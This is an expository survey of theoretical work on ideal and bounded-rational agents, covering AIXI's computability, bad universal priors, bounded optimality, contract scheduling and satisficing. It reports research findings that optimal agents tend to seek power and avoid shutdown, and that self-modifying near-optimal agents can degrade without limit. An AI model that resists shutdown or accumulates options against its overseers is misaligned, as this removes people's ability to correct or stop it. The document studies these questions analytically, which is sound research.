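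Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the logical form of the question. The claim that a program halts has the form "there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped". Running the program will eventually confirm this claim if it is true, but can never confirm that it is false. The claim that a program keeps producing output forever has the form "for every n, there is a number of steps after which the program has produced n symbols". Running the program can't confirm whether this claim is true or false, however long it runs. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" can make a question harder.

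Four levels matter here. Δ1 holds the computable problems and Δ2 the limit computable ones. Δ3 holds the problems that would be limit computable for a machine that could look up whether any ordinary program halts, and Δ4 is one level higher again. Leike and Hutter show that each agent in this table belongs at the stated level or below:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within epsilon of optimal |
|---|---|---|
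| Knows a computable environment that never stops responding | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI with discounting, counting every reward it earns | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Δ4 | Δ3 |

Like the planner for a discounted POMDP, the agent in the top row can get within epsilon of the optimum but cannot always tell when two actions are tied. Ties cause the same problem for AIXI, and accepting a loss of epsilon lowers the bound by one level in every row.

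AIXI is harder to approximate than the known environment because of its weights. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that reproduce the agent's history. This total only rises towards the true value, but nobody can say how far it still has to go, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may yet print the right percepts. The probability of the next percept is one such total divided by another, so the computer's estimate of it can rise and fall many times before it settles.

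Limit computability therefore doesn't provide a way to calculate when to stop. If someone could calculate when the estimate was close enough, they could run the program until then, and the problem would be computable. The planner for a discounted POMDP can calculate how far ahead to look. An approximation to AIXI can cut off the distant future in the same way, but it has no comparable rule for when to stop running programs.

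The original definition is harder still because it counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. A program may stop producing percepts, which one can think of as the end of the world or the agent's death. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action earns a reward of 1 before the environment ends, while another earns a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the tiny reward. To apply its definition, it has to find out which programs never stop producing output, which no amount of waiting can settle. Leike and Hutter replace the definition with one that counts every reward when the agent earns it. This gives their main result, a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon that is always within epsilon of optimal. The epsilon can shrink towards zero over time.

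The paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable. The proof covers the original infinite-horizon version on certain universal machines, where even a policy within a fixed epsilon of optimal is not limit computable. For every universal machine, the paper proves only the weaker result that AIXI is not computable.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. This is a weak requirement, because a program would meet it even if its answers were worthless for the first 10^100 steps and correct only afterwards.

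### AIXItl, a version with a time limit

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter also asks how well an agent could do with limited time for each decision. Ideally, the agent would take at most t steps per decision and be at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit. Hutter warns that such an agent may not exist, and settles for one that takes c × t steps, where c is a constant.

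AIXItl considers every program of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its own future reward. AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a formal proof that the estimates are never too high, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This requirement prevents a poor program from being selected because it overestimates its reward, but it also excludes good programs for which no short proof exists.

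Hutter puts the computation time on the order of t × 2^l. The factor 2^l is constant in that it does not depend on t, but it is about 10^30 for programs of 100 bits (about twelve characters of text) and about 10^2408 for programs of 1,000 bytes.

Hutter describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any agent with limits t and l, but AIXItl itself exceeds the limit t, since it needs about t × 2^l steps. On a machine that can run that many steps, some other program might use them far better. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made a similar criticism of the whole approach, which led them to propose the best program for a given machine as the standard instead.

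Less general approximations have been more practical. Joel Veness and colleagues built one that considers a restricted class of predictive models instead of all programs, and samples possible futures at random instead of examining every one. It learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

### The choice of universal machine

Hutter presented AIXI in 2003 as a theory without adjustable parameters, but its formula depends on the choice of a universal machine, which determines each program's length and therefore its weight. For pure prediction, the choice matters little. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, a bad choice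 of machine adds only a limited number of errors before the data outweigh the initial bias.

An agent learns little about actions it does not take, so it may never collect the data that would correct its bias. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. Their prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that yields a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from the policy. All other environments together get a weight of ε/2. As long as the agent follows the policy, the first environment produces the same percepts as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence ever counts against it.

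With ε = 0.01 and values on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent gives the ordinary mixture a probability of about 0.0099. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. They also construct an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. Under this prior, every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, which makes all actions equally good in expectation and every policy optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from acting at all.

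These constructions undermine the theorems that made AIXI look like the best possible agent. If the measure of intelligence uses a different universal machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that always does nothing.

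AIXI's defenders can reply that the bad machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter concede this for the indifference prior, since every program on its machine is longer than the agent's lifetime, and a longer lifetime needs a different machine. But a defender who wants to exclude such machines has to say which ones are natural, and Leike and Hutter report no prospect of an answer. They still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, and they suggest making it explore more than its own calculations recommend, or making it optimistic about what it has not tried.

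Forced exploration would free an agent from a false dogma, but it would also lead the agent into real traps, because an agent that has always obeyed cannot tell a false threat from a true one. Forced exploration therefore works best in environments where mistakes are reversible, and AIXI was supposed to work without that assumption.

### Worlds that contain other agents

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore outside the class of environments the first one considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) reviews several attempts to fix this problem.

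One repair uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the probable output of programs that can consult the same device. It avoids self-referential paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. If AIXI's hypotheses include programs with access to the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it reasons about, and it can consider worlds that contain copies of itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so this version of AIXI has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underrated, but they name the agent's unbounded computing power as one serious limitation.

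*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to define a class of policies for players who reason about one another. Because each player assigns some positive probability to what the others will actually do, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, so none can gain much by changing strategy alone. The construction requires all players to use the same oracle, which the paper concedes is hard to justify as a model of real players.

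Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both the environment and its own policy. It predicts its own later actions and plans only one step ahead, so it does not search the whole tree of future actions. Its guarantees assume that an optimal policy is among those it considers.

Wyeth and Hutter also study the simplest change, having Solomonoff's method predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. If an adversary chooses its actions, the agent can fail to learn an environment whose percept repeats the last action. After a standard correction that makes the probabilities sum to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself.

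These variants extend the ideal to worlds that contain other agents, but computing it is still infeasible. They also do not settle how an agent should act when it is a small part of its world. The view that such an agent should never stop learning starts from this question.

### When the agent is only nearly optimal

If real agents only ever approximate the ideal, theorems about the ideal are useful to a designer only to the extent that they still hold for agents that approximate it. For example, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent, provided that it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the same ability can ruin an agent that is only epsilon-optimal.

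At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use at the next step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and epsilon is 0.1, so a policy can collect at most 10 from any step onward. Suppose also that the agent replaces its policy with one that is excellent for 44 steps and earns nothing afterwards. Measured from the start, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1, so an epsilon-optimal agent may accept the replacement, even though the loss measured from step 45 is the full 10.

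An agent that could not rewrite itself, and stayed within epsilon of optimal in every situation, would never lose more than 0.1 from any step onward. A self-modifying agent is bound by that limit only at the start, because its replacement need not be epsilon-optimal at all. Tětek and colleagues prove that its expected loss at step t is at most

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ),

and that some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound. In the example, the possible loss grows from 0.1 at the first step to about 1 at step 23 and reaches 10 at step 45. Heavier discounting makes it grow faster.

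Other imperfections do not get worse with time. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors. The option to self-modify does not increase the most such an agent can lose, because it never chooses a change that looks harmful by its own nearly correct standards. In the example, an agent whose reward function is off by at most 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2 out of 10, and one whose probabilities are off by at most 0.01 loses at most about 1.65.

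The exponential result is a worst case that assumes the agent has unlimited power to modify itself, no human can step in, and its errors occur where they do the most damage. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline like this. The decline also does not matter to someone who truly values the future at the discounted rate, but it does matter if, as the researchers think is likely, designers use a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

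The theorem of Everitt and colleagues is correct for perfect agents, and setting epsilon to zero in the new bound recovers it. But the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent with an epsilon of 0.1, or even 0.000001, because a smaller epsilon only delays the possible collapse. With a discount factor of 0.9, dividing epsilon by 100,000 delays it by about 110 steps.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a second case in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the value an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over many reward functions. They prove that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An agent that maximises average reward will also tend to avoid being shut down, because it can't reach any other state after shutdown.

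An appendix to the paper shows how this can change for a bounded agent. A policy that buys the winning lottery ticket exists, but it would be odd to say that a reader therefore has the power to win the lottery. In the appendix's example, an agent chooses left or right and then picks one of 10^(10^10) actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth.

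If the final states have independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent can expect 3/4 on the right, where it takes the best of three, and 2/3 on the left, where it takes the best of two. An agent that has learned the environment by trying actions at random will almost certainly not have found the two rare final states on the right, so it can expect only 1/2 there and still 2/3 on the left. The left therefore gives it more power.

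To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy in their definition with the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. An agent can then gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state. They do not prove that bounded agents tend to seek power in this sense. They expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, but caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. The example does not refute the general idea of seeking power, but it shows that predicting where a bounded agent will go requires knowing what it has learned as well as the layout of its environment.

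### An ideal as a guide

Defenders of the unbounded standard can accept all of this. An unreachable ideal can still guide design, and if it is precise, people can find its flaws. Leike and Hutter could show that the original AIXI prefers a tiny reward to a large one, and that it can be trapped by a dogma, because Hutter had defined it exactly. Tětek and colleagues could measure the harm from imperfect optimisation because Everitt and colleagues had first worked out how a perfect optimiser would behave.

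*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence on similar grounds. It accepts that neither AIXI nor the measure of intelligence is computable and that the known approximations are impractical, but takes those approximations to suggest that, with the right algorithms, an agent's score can in principle keep improving with more computing power and data. Limit computability alone does not guarantee steady improvement, since an estimate that is still fluctuating can lead to a worse action after more computation. AIXItl has a stronger guarantee because raising its limits only adds programs for it to choose from, but it requires an exponential amount of computation.

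The case for keeping the unbounded optimum as the standard is strongest when the standard is used to choose a goal. Given a universal machine and a discount factor, AIXI's formula defines what a designer is trying to approximate. It does not specify how a designer with a million steps of computation per decision should use them, and a program that achieves nearly the same value as AIXI today may still behave quite differently from it later.

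## The view that the standard should be the best program for a given machine

AIXI's formula ranks every possible policy without regard to the computer that has to run it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that a designer should look for the program that performs best among all those the available machine can run. They call an agent that runs such a program bounded-optimal. In their view, the theory of perfect agents had given so little guidance that people who built chess programs and similar systems mostly relied on trial and error.

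### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties a researcher might want in an agent. Each refers to utility, a number that measures how well things turned out and replaces total reward.

- A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed so far. It needs no time to work this action out. AIXI is an agent of this kind.
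- A calculatively rational agent eventually outputs the action that was the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program that searches the whole game tree has this property, although it may take 10^50 times too long.
- A metalevel rational agent finds, for each decision, the best combination of computations and action, counting the time that the computations take.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility on its machine.

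Most theoretical work in artificial intelligence had aimed at calculative rationality. Russell and Subramanian suspect that calculatively rational programs are often poor starting points for reaching bounded optimality, though they admit they have not proved this.

Metalevel rationality takes time into account, but choosing the best computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original decision. The statistician I. J. Good, who proposed this standard in 1971, suggested a fairly simple procedure for deciding which chess moves to examine. The procedure was far from optimal, and Russell and Subramanian do not see how to justify it by his standard if each decision is considered separately. A designer who considers all the decisions a program will ever face can justify a quick, rough procedure by its average results. Metalevel rationality and the best-program standard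 coincide only for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation.

### The best function and the best program

An agent function gives an action for each history of percepts, so it is a policy in the sense used so far. One of its possible actions is to do nothing, which is what an agent does while it is still thinking. An architecture, M, is a machine that runs a program one time step at a time. At each step, it takes the program's internal state and the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state and an action. A program l running on M therefore implements an agent function, written Agent(l, M). The feasible functions are those that some program implements on M:

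Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Let **E** be a set of environments with a probability for each, and let V be the expected utility over that set. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality are then solutions to two different problems:

f_opt = argmax of V(f, **E**) over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, **E**) over all programs l that M can run

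Feasibility is a stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually produces the right output, but it is feasible only if some program on M produces that output at the right time. Perfect chess is computable, but a program that searched the whole game tree on an ordinary computer under tournament rules would still be searching when it lost on time, so the agent function it implements is to make no move.

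Memory also limits what is feasible. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. For 27 decisions, with two possible observations and two actions each time, there are 2^(2^27 − 1) policy trees, roughly the square of the number of programs. Almost none of these policies would therefore be feasible on the computer, however fast it was, although all of them are computable.

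M can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest expected utility. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, whereas f_opt is usually not feasible. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell explains that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. Finding that solution may be extremely difficult, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer.

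The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program does not have to contain it. The definition also does not require the agent to have beliefs, make plans or reason logically. If a table of reflexes scores higher than any planner that fits on the machine, the table is bounded-optimal. Russell concludes in his 2017 talk that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded agent, because applying it means asking what the agent should do when the agent cannot calculate the answer. In his view, one can only ask which program would do best on average over the decisions the agent will face.

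Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for a narrower idea. His workshop paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* describes a medical system that can estimate a probability in several ways. One method is more precise in the long run, and another gives a useful answer sooner. The system should select the method with the greatest net value for the patient, so it may switch to the faster one if the patient suddenly gets worse. Horvitz notes that someone has to limit the effort that goes into choosing, or the system would also have to reason about how to choose, and so on without end. He optimises over a given list of methods and chooses again for each problem, whereas Russell and Subramanian optimise over all the programs a machine can run, and the designer chooses one before the agent starts.

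### Three rules and a random deadline

To prove that a program is bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian study a very simple kind of agent. It has a set of decision procedures, or rules. Each rule takes a fixed time to output an action, and its quality is the expected reward for taking that action. In their example there are three:

- r1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
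- r3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent gets a signal and immediately takes the action from the best rule it has finished. If it has not finished any, it earns nothing. A program is a sequence of rules to run one after another.

Suppose the agent runs r1 and then r2. It finishes r1 after 2 seconds and r2 after 7. The deadline falls before 2 seconds with probability 0.2, and the agent then earns nothing. It falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, for a reward of 0.2, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, for a reward of 0.5. The program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of the other sequences:

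| Program | Finishing times within 10 seconds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 | 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 2 and 7 | 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 2 and 9 | 0.21 |
| r2, r3 | 5 only | 0.25 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 2 and 7 only | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian give r1 followed by r2 as a bounded-optimal program, but r2 alone is just as good. They tie because each rule's quality is proportional to its running time. Running r1 first gives the agent an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds it spends on r2, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward. But it also delays r2's answer, of quality 0.5, by 2 seconds, which subtracts 0.1. If r1 had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would have an expected reward of 0.30, and no single rule would have more than 0.25. Running a quick rule first therefore helps when it has more quality per second of running time than the slower rule.

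An agent that needed no time to compute would take r3's action at once and earn 0.7. On the real machine, a program that computes the same action earns only 0.21, less than the cruder r2 earns. The best program in this example therefore does not compute the best action. Which program is best also depends on the machine, since r3 earns more than r2 on one that is more than 20 percent faster.

A bounded-optimal program can still do badly in a particular case. If the deadline falls at 3 seconds, an agent that runs r2 gets nothing, while r1 would have earned 0.2. But r2 is still at least as good on average as any other program, because the agent cannot know when the deadline will fall.

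### Finding the best sequence

Russell and Subramanian prove which sequence is best for three kinds of time pressure. If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. This is r2 for a deadline of 6 seconds and r3 for 8 seconds. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the result's value by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the single rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time. When c is 0.05 per second, r3 is best, with a value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. In both cases the agent acts on only one result, so running any other rule wastes time.

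When the deadline is random, the best program may contain several rules. The designer only has to consider sequences that run rules in order of increasing quality, because a worse rule that comes after a better one never changes the agent's action and can be removed. That leaves one sequence for each selection of rules, or 2^n sequences for n rules, which is about a trillion for 40 rules.

Dynamic programming finds the best one without listing them all. Number the rules in order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t. Then

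S(i, t) = max over k < i of [ S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) × (1 − P(t)) ],

where t_i is the running time of rule i and P(t) is the probability that the deadline comes by time t. Taking k = 0 stands for running no earlier rule, with a quality of 0. Adding rule i improves the agent's answer from q_k to q_i, but this matters only if the deadline comes after t. In the example, r1 alone is worth 0.16, and adding r2 contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives 0.25 again.

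This method takes a number of steps proportional to n²L, where L is the combined running time of all the rules. It does not run in polynomial time, because a short input can specify a very large L. A version that rounds the numbers can get within any chosen percentage of the best value in polynomial time. The exact problem is easier for some deadline distributions. Solving it takes about n² steps if the deadline is exponentially distributed or uniformly distributed over a period longer than L. If the period is shorter than L, as in the three-rule example, it takes about n³ steps.

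Russell and Subramanian do not know whether the general problem is hard. They report John Binder's result that an algorithm that can only look up P(t) one point at a time needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian then apply these algorithms to a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends it to the right bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine must deal with each one before the next arrives. The reward is 1 if a letter goes to the right bin, 0 if it goes to a wrong one, and somewhere in between if the machine immediately rejects it. In 1992, Bernhard Boser and colleagues described a real machine of this kind, which used a single neural network on a chip.

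The simulation has 40 networks, with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assume that a network that runs for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). Accuracy is therefore about 59 percent after one second, 83 percent after two and 99 percent after five. Each extra second adds less accuracy than the one before, which is the condition under which a sequence can beat a single rule.

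They compare four programs. The first is the bounded-optimal sequence of networks, and the second is the best single network. The other two follow rules of thumb. One uses the network that finishes in time for 50 percent of letters, and the other uses the network that finishes in time for 90 percent. All four reject a letter if they have no better answer when the next letter arrives.

The sequence and the best single network both do best when about six letters arrive per minute. At that rate, the sequence earns about 7 percent more utility per second than the single network. When letters arrive more slowly, the sequence's advantage comes from rejecting fewer of them, because a fast network has usually produced an answer even if a slower one is still running. The rules of thumb are less reliable, because the 90 percent rule does poorly when the average gap is 3 seconds or less, and the 50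 percent rule falls far behind the best single network when the average gap exceeds 5 seconds.

In another test, the gaps always averaged 20 seconds, but their spread varied. The sequence earned about as much with widely varying gaps as with regular ones, and its lead over the best single network grew as the spread increased. Russell and Subramanian infer that an agent facing unpredictable demands should have a range of default behaviours, from quick and crude to slow and accurate.

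The 7 percent improvement comes from simulated networks with an assumed accuracy curve, so it does not show how much a real sorting office would gain. Russell and Subramanian emphasise that the improvement requires no extra computation, but their model does not account for the memory needed to store several networks.

### Learning the rules

Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who does not know each rule's quality in advance and has to learn the rules from examples. A learning algorithm trains one rule for each possible running time and estimates its quality, and the designer then arranges the rules using the methods above. Each learned rule only has to come close to the best available rule with the same running time, even if no available rule is correct. For some classes of rules, a polynomial number of examples is enough to do this.

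Suppose that each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with its running time, and that each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth. The theorem states that

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q,

where l is the program that the designer constructs.

The first term accounts for the loss from using worse rules. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, so replacing every rule with one that is at most ε worse lowers the value by at most ε. The second term accounts for the loss from the designer's choice among sequences. If ε_q is 0.01, sequences with values of 0.90 and 0.88 may both appear to have a value of 0.89. The designer may then choose the worse one and lose 0.02, twice the error in each estimate.

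Each rule may miss its accuracy target with a small probability δ, and each estimate with a small probability δ_q. Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best sequence. This appears too generous, because the designer chooses from all n learned rules and an overestimate of any of them could lead to a bad choice. The calculation should therefore use n instead of m.

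For the mail sorter, n is 40. With ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01 and both probabilities equal to 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 with at least 92 percent probability. By the standard formula, estimating one network's accuracy this precisely takes about 38,000 letters, or a little over four days of mail at six letters per minute.

### Ignoring constant factors

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine. In the three-rule example, a 20 percent increase in speed changed which rule was best. Complexity theory avoids a similar problem by ignoring constant factors, so an algorithm that takes n log n steps counts as better than one that takes n² steps, whichever computer runs them. Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, by also ignoring constant factors.

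Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l obtains on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times faster or has k times more memory. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

The program l may not be the best one for M, but in all sufficiently complex environments, l on a machine k times better than M would do at least as well as any program on M. Russell and Subramanian also define an average-case version, which uses the expected value instead of the lowest value.

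The definition improves the machine instead of giving the program k times as long, because these programs control when they stop and act. Optimal algorithms in the ordinary sense are a special case. Suppose an agent earns nothing for a wrong answer and a positive reward for a correct one, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. A program is then asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

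The looser standard is useful only if k is small. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster could satisfy the definition and still be useless on its owner's machine. But a small factor often makes little difference. If the best algorithm for a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a machine that is four times faster can only solve problems larger by 2 in the same time.

### One program for any deadline

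A program that is best for one deadline may be poor for another, and a designer often doesn't know which deadline the agent will face. Russell and Subramanian show how to build a universal program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every deadline in a family. The construction comes from earlier work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. The agent runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer it has found.

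The doubling slows the agent by at most a factor of four. Suppose each run uses all the time it has. The worst moment for a deadline is just before a run ends. For example, the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total. If the deadline comes just before then, the longest finished run took 4 seconds, and the ratio of elapsed time to the length of that run is almost 15/4, or 3.75. In general, just before the run of 2^(j+1) seconds ends, the elapsed time is almost 2^(j+2) − 1 seconds and the longest finished run took 2^j seconds, so the ratio approaches 4 as j grows but never reaches it. On a machine four times faster, the agent has therefore always completed a run at least as good as one that used all the time available on the original machine.

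Doubling the running time each time works better than multiplying it by any other fixed number. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at b = 2 and is 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) reports a 1999 proof that no schedule on a single processor can do better than 4. It also proves that when several processors share the runs, the best possible ratio is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and approaches 1 as the number of processors grows.

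For the three rules, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are to run nothing, r1, r1 and r3. On the original machine, with a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, this universal program is worth 0.16, because r3 finishes only after 11 seconds. On a machine four times faster, r1 finishes after 0.5 seconds and r3 after 2.75, so the program is worth about 0.55. That is more than twice the 0.25 that the best program earns on the original machine, and slightly less than the 0.58 that the best program for this deadline would earn on the faster one.

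The factor of four applies when each program in the series is the best for its own deadline. If the programs are only asymptotically bounded-optimal, each with its own speedup factor, the universal program needs a machine faster by four times the largest of those factors.

The agent also has to know when to stop. If it gets a signal when the deadline arrives, it acts on its best answer. If each second of delay instead lowers utility by a fixed amount, there is no signal, and the right time to stop depends on that amount. The designer then has to give the program a target quality at which to stop, much as in satisficing, where an agent accepts the first option that is good enough. The target is the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach, so the universal program still needs some information about the time pressure.

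Universal programs can also serve as parts of larger ones, with one's output becoming another's input. The designer must then decide how to divide the available time among the parts. Zilberstein and Russell found a method that does this in time proportional to the size of the system if the parts form a tree in which each part has a limited number of branches.

### When less memory changes the answer

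The examples so far limit an agent's speed, and a faster machine always helps. Limiting memory can change the best behaviour in a more surprising way when two agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, both have reason to defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, both have reason to defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In every equilibrium, players without limits defect in every round.

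Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that this can change if the players' strategies have to run on finite automata. A finite automaton is a very simple computer with a fixed number of states, called its size. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action together determine its next state.

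An automaton needs at least 100 states to cooperate with a cooperative partner for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state before the end and repeat its moves from there, so it could not defect in the last round without having defected earlier.

The theorem, as Neyman states it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also covers automata large enough to count the rounds. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With k = 10 and a million rounds, this range runs from 4 to 10^60 states, if a million rounds is enough for the theorem to apply. The equilibrium requires the players to choose their automata at random from some set.

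If both automata can have exponentially many states in the number of rounds, every equilibrium leads to constant defection, as it does without bounds on the automata. A more general theorem by Neyman shows that cooperation is possible as long as the size of the smaller automaton grows more slowly than exponentially.

Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. The theorem supports their decision to compare programs rather than actions, because defecting in the last round still gives a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other player does. However, it shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. The players may settle on a different one, and each player's best program depends on the other's.

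### What the proofs leave out

Russell and Subramanian proved their strict optimality results only for sequences of given rules, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when the designer can choose from a larger class of programs. Their proofs treat each rule as indivisible, so they exclude programs that reuse partial results from one network in the next. Such a program might beat the best sequence, and they mention rules of this kind as a subject for further work. They also assume that a signal announces a random deadline when it arrives, and they do not treat the case without such a signal.

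The tasks are also episodic. The agent makes one decision, collects its reward and starts a new problem that its earlier decisions do not affect. A letter in the wrong bin has no effect on the next letter. The hardness results for planning depend on features that this assumption excludes, such as actions with delayed consequences and hidden states the agent must track. An owner with three hundred machines and one repairer could treat a whole planning algorithm as a single rule and use the theorems to decide when to run it, but she would still need another way to write the algorithm.

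In the learning theorem, a separate learner trains the agent's rules beforehand, and its computing time does not count against the agent's. The learner also relies on examples that all come from the same distribution. An agent that learns while acting may not have such examples, because its actions can change the situations it meets later. Russell and Subramanian leave open how their definition applies to an agent that contains its own learner. They write that if such an agent's program is too small for its environment, there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

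## The view that agents should weigh the cost of thinking

The designer of a bounded-optimal agent chooses its program in advance, and that program need not reason about time or memory. Other researchers want the agent itself to decide how much to think. In their view, a computation is an action like any other. It uses time or energy and may lead to a better choice, so the agent should perform it only if the expected improvement outweighs the time or energy used.

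### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who is assumed to know most of what matters about his environment and to be able to calculate his best action. Simon wanted a model for organisms with limited information and computing power. He proposed satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it.

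*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for less than $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She books the first room that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she treats a $149 room the same as a $1 room and rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away.

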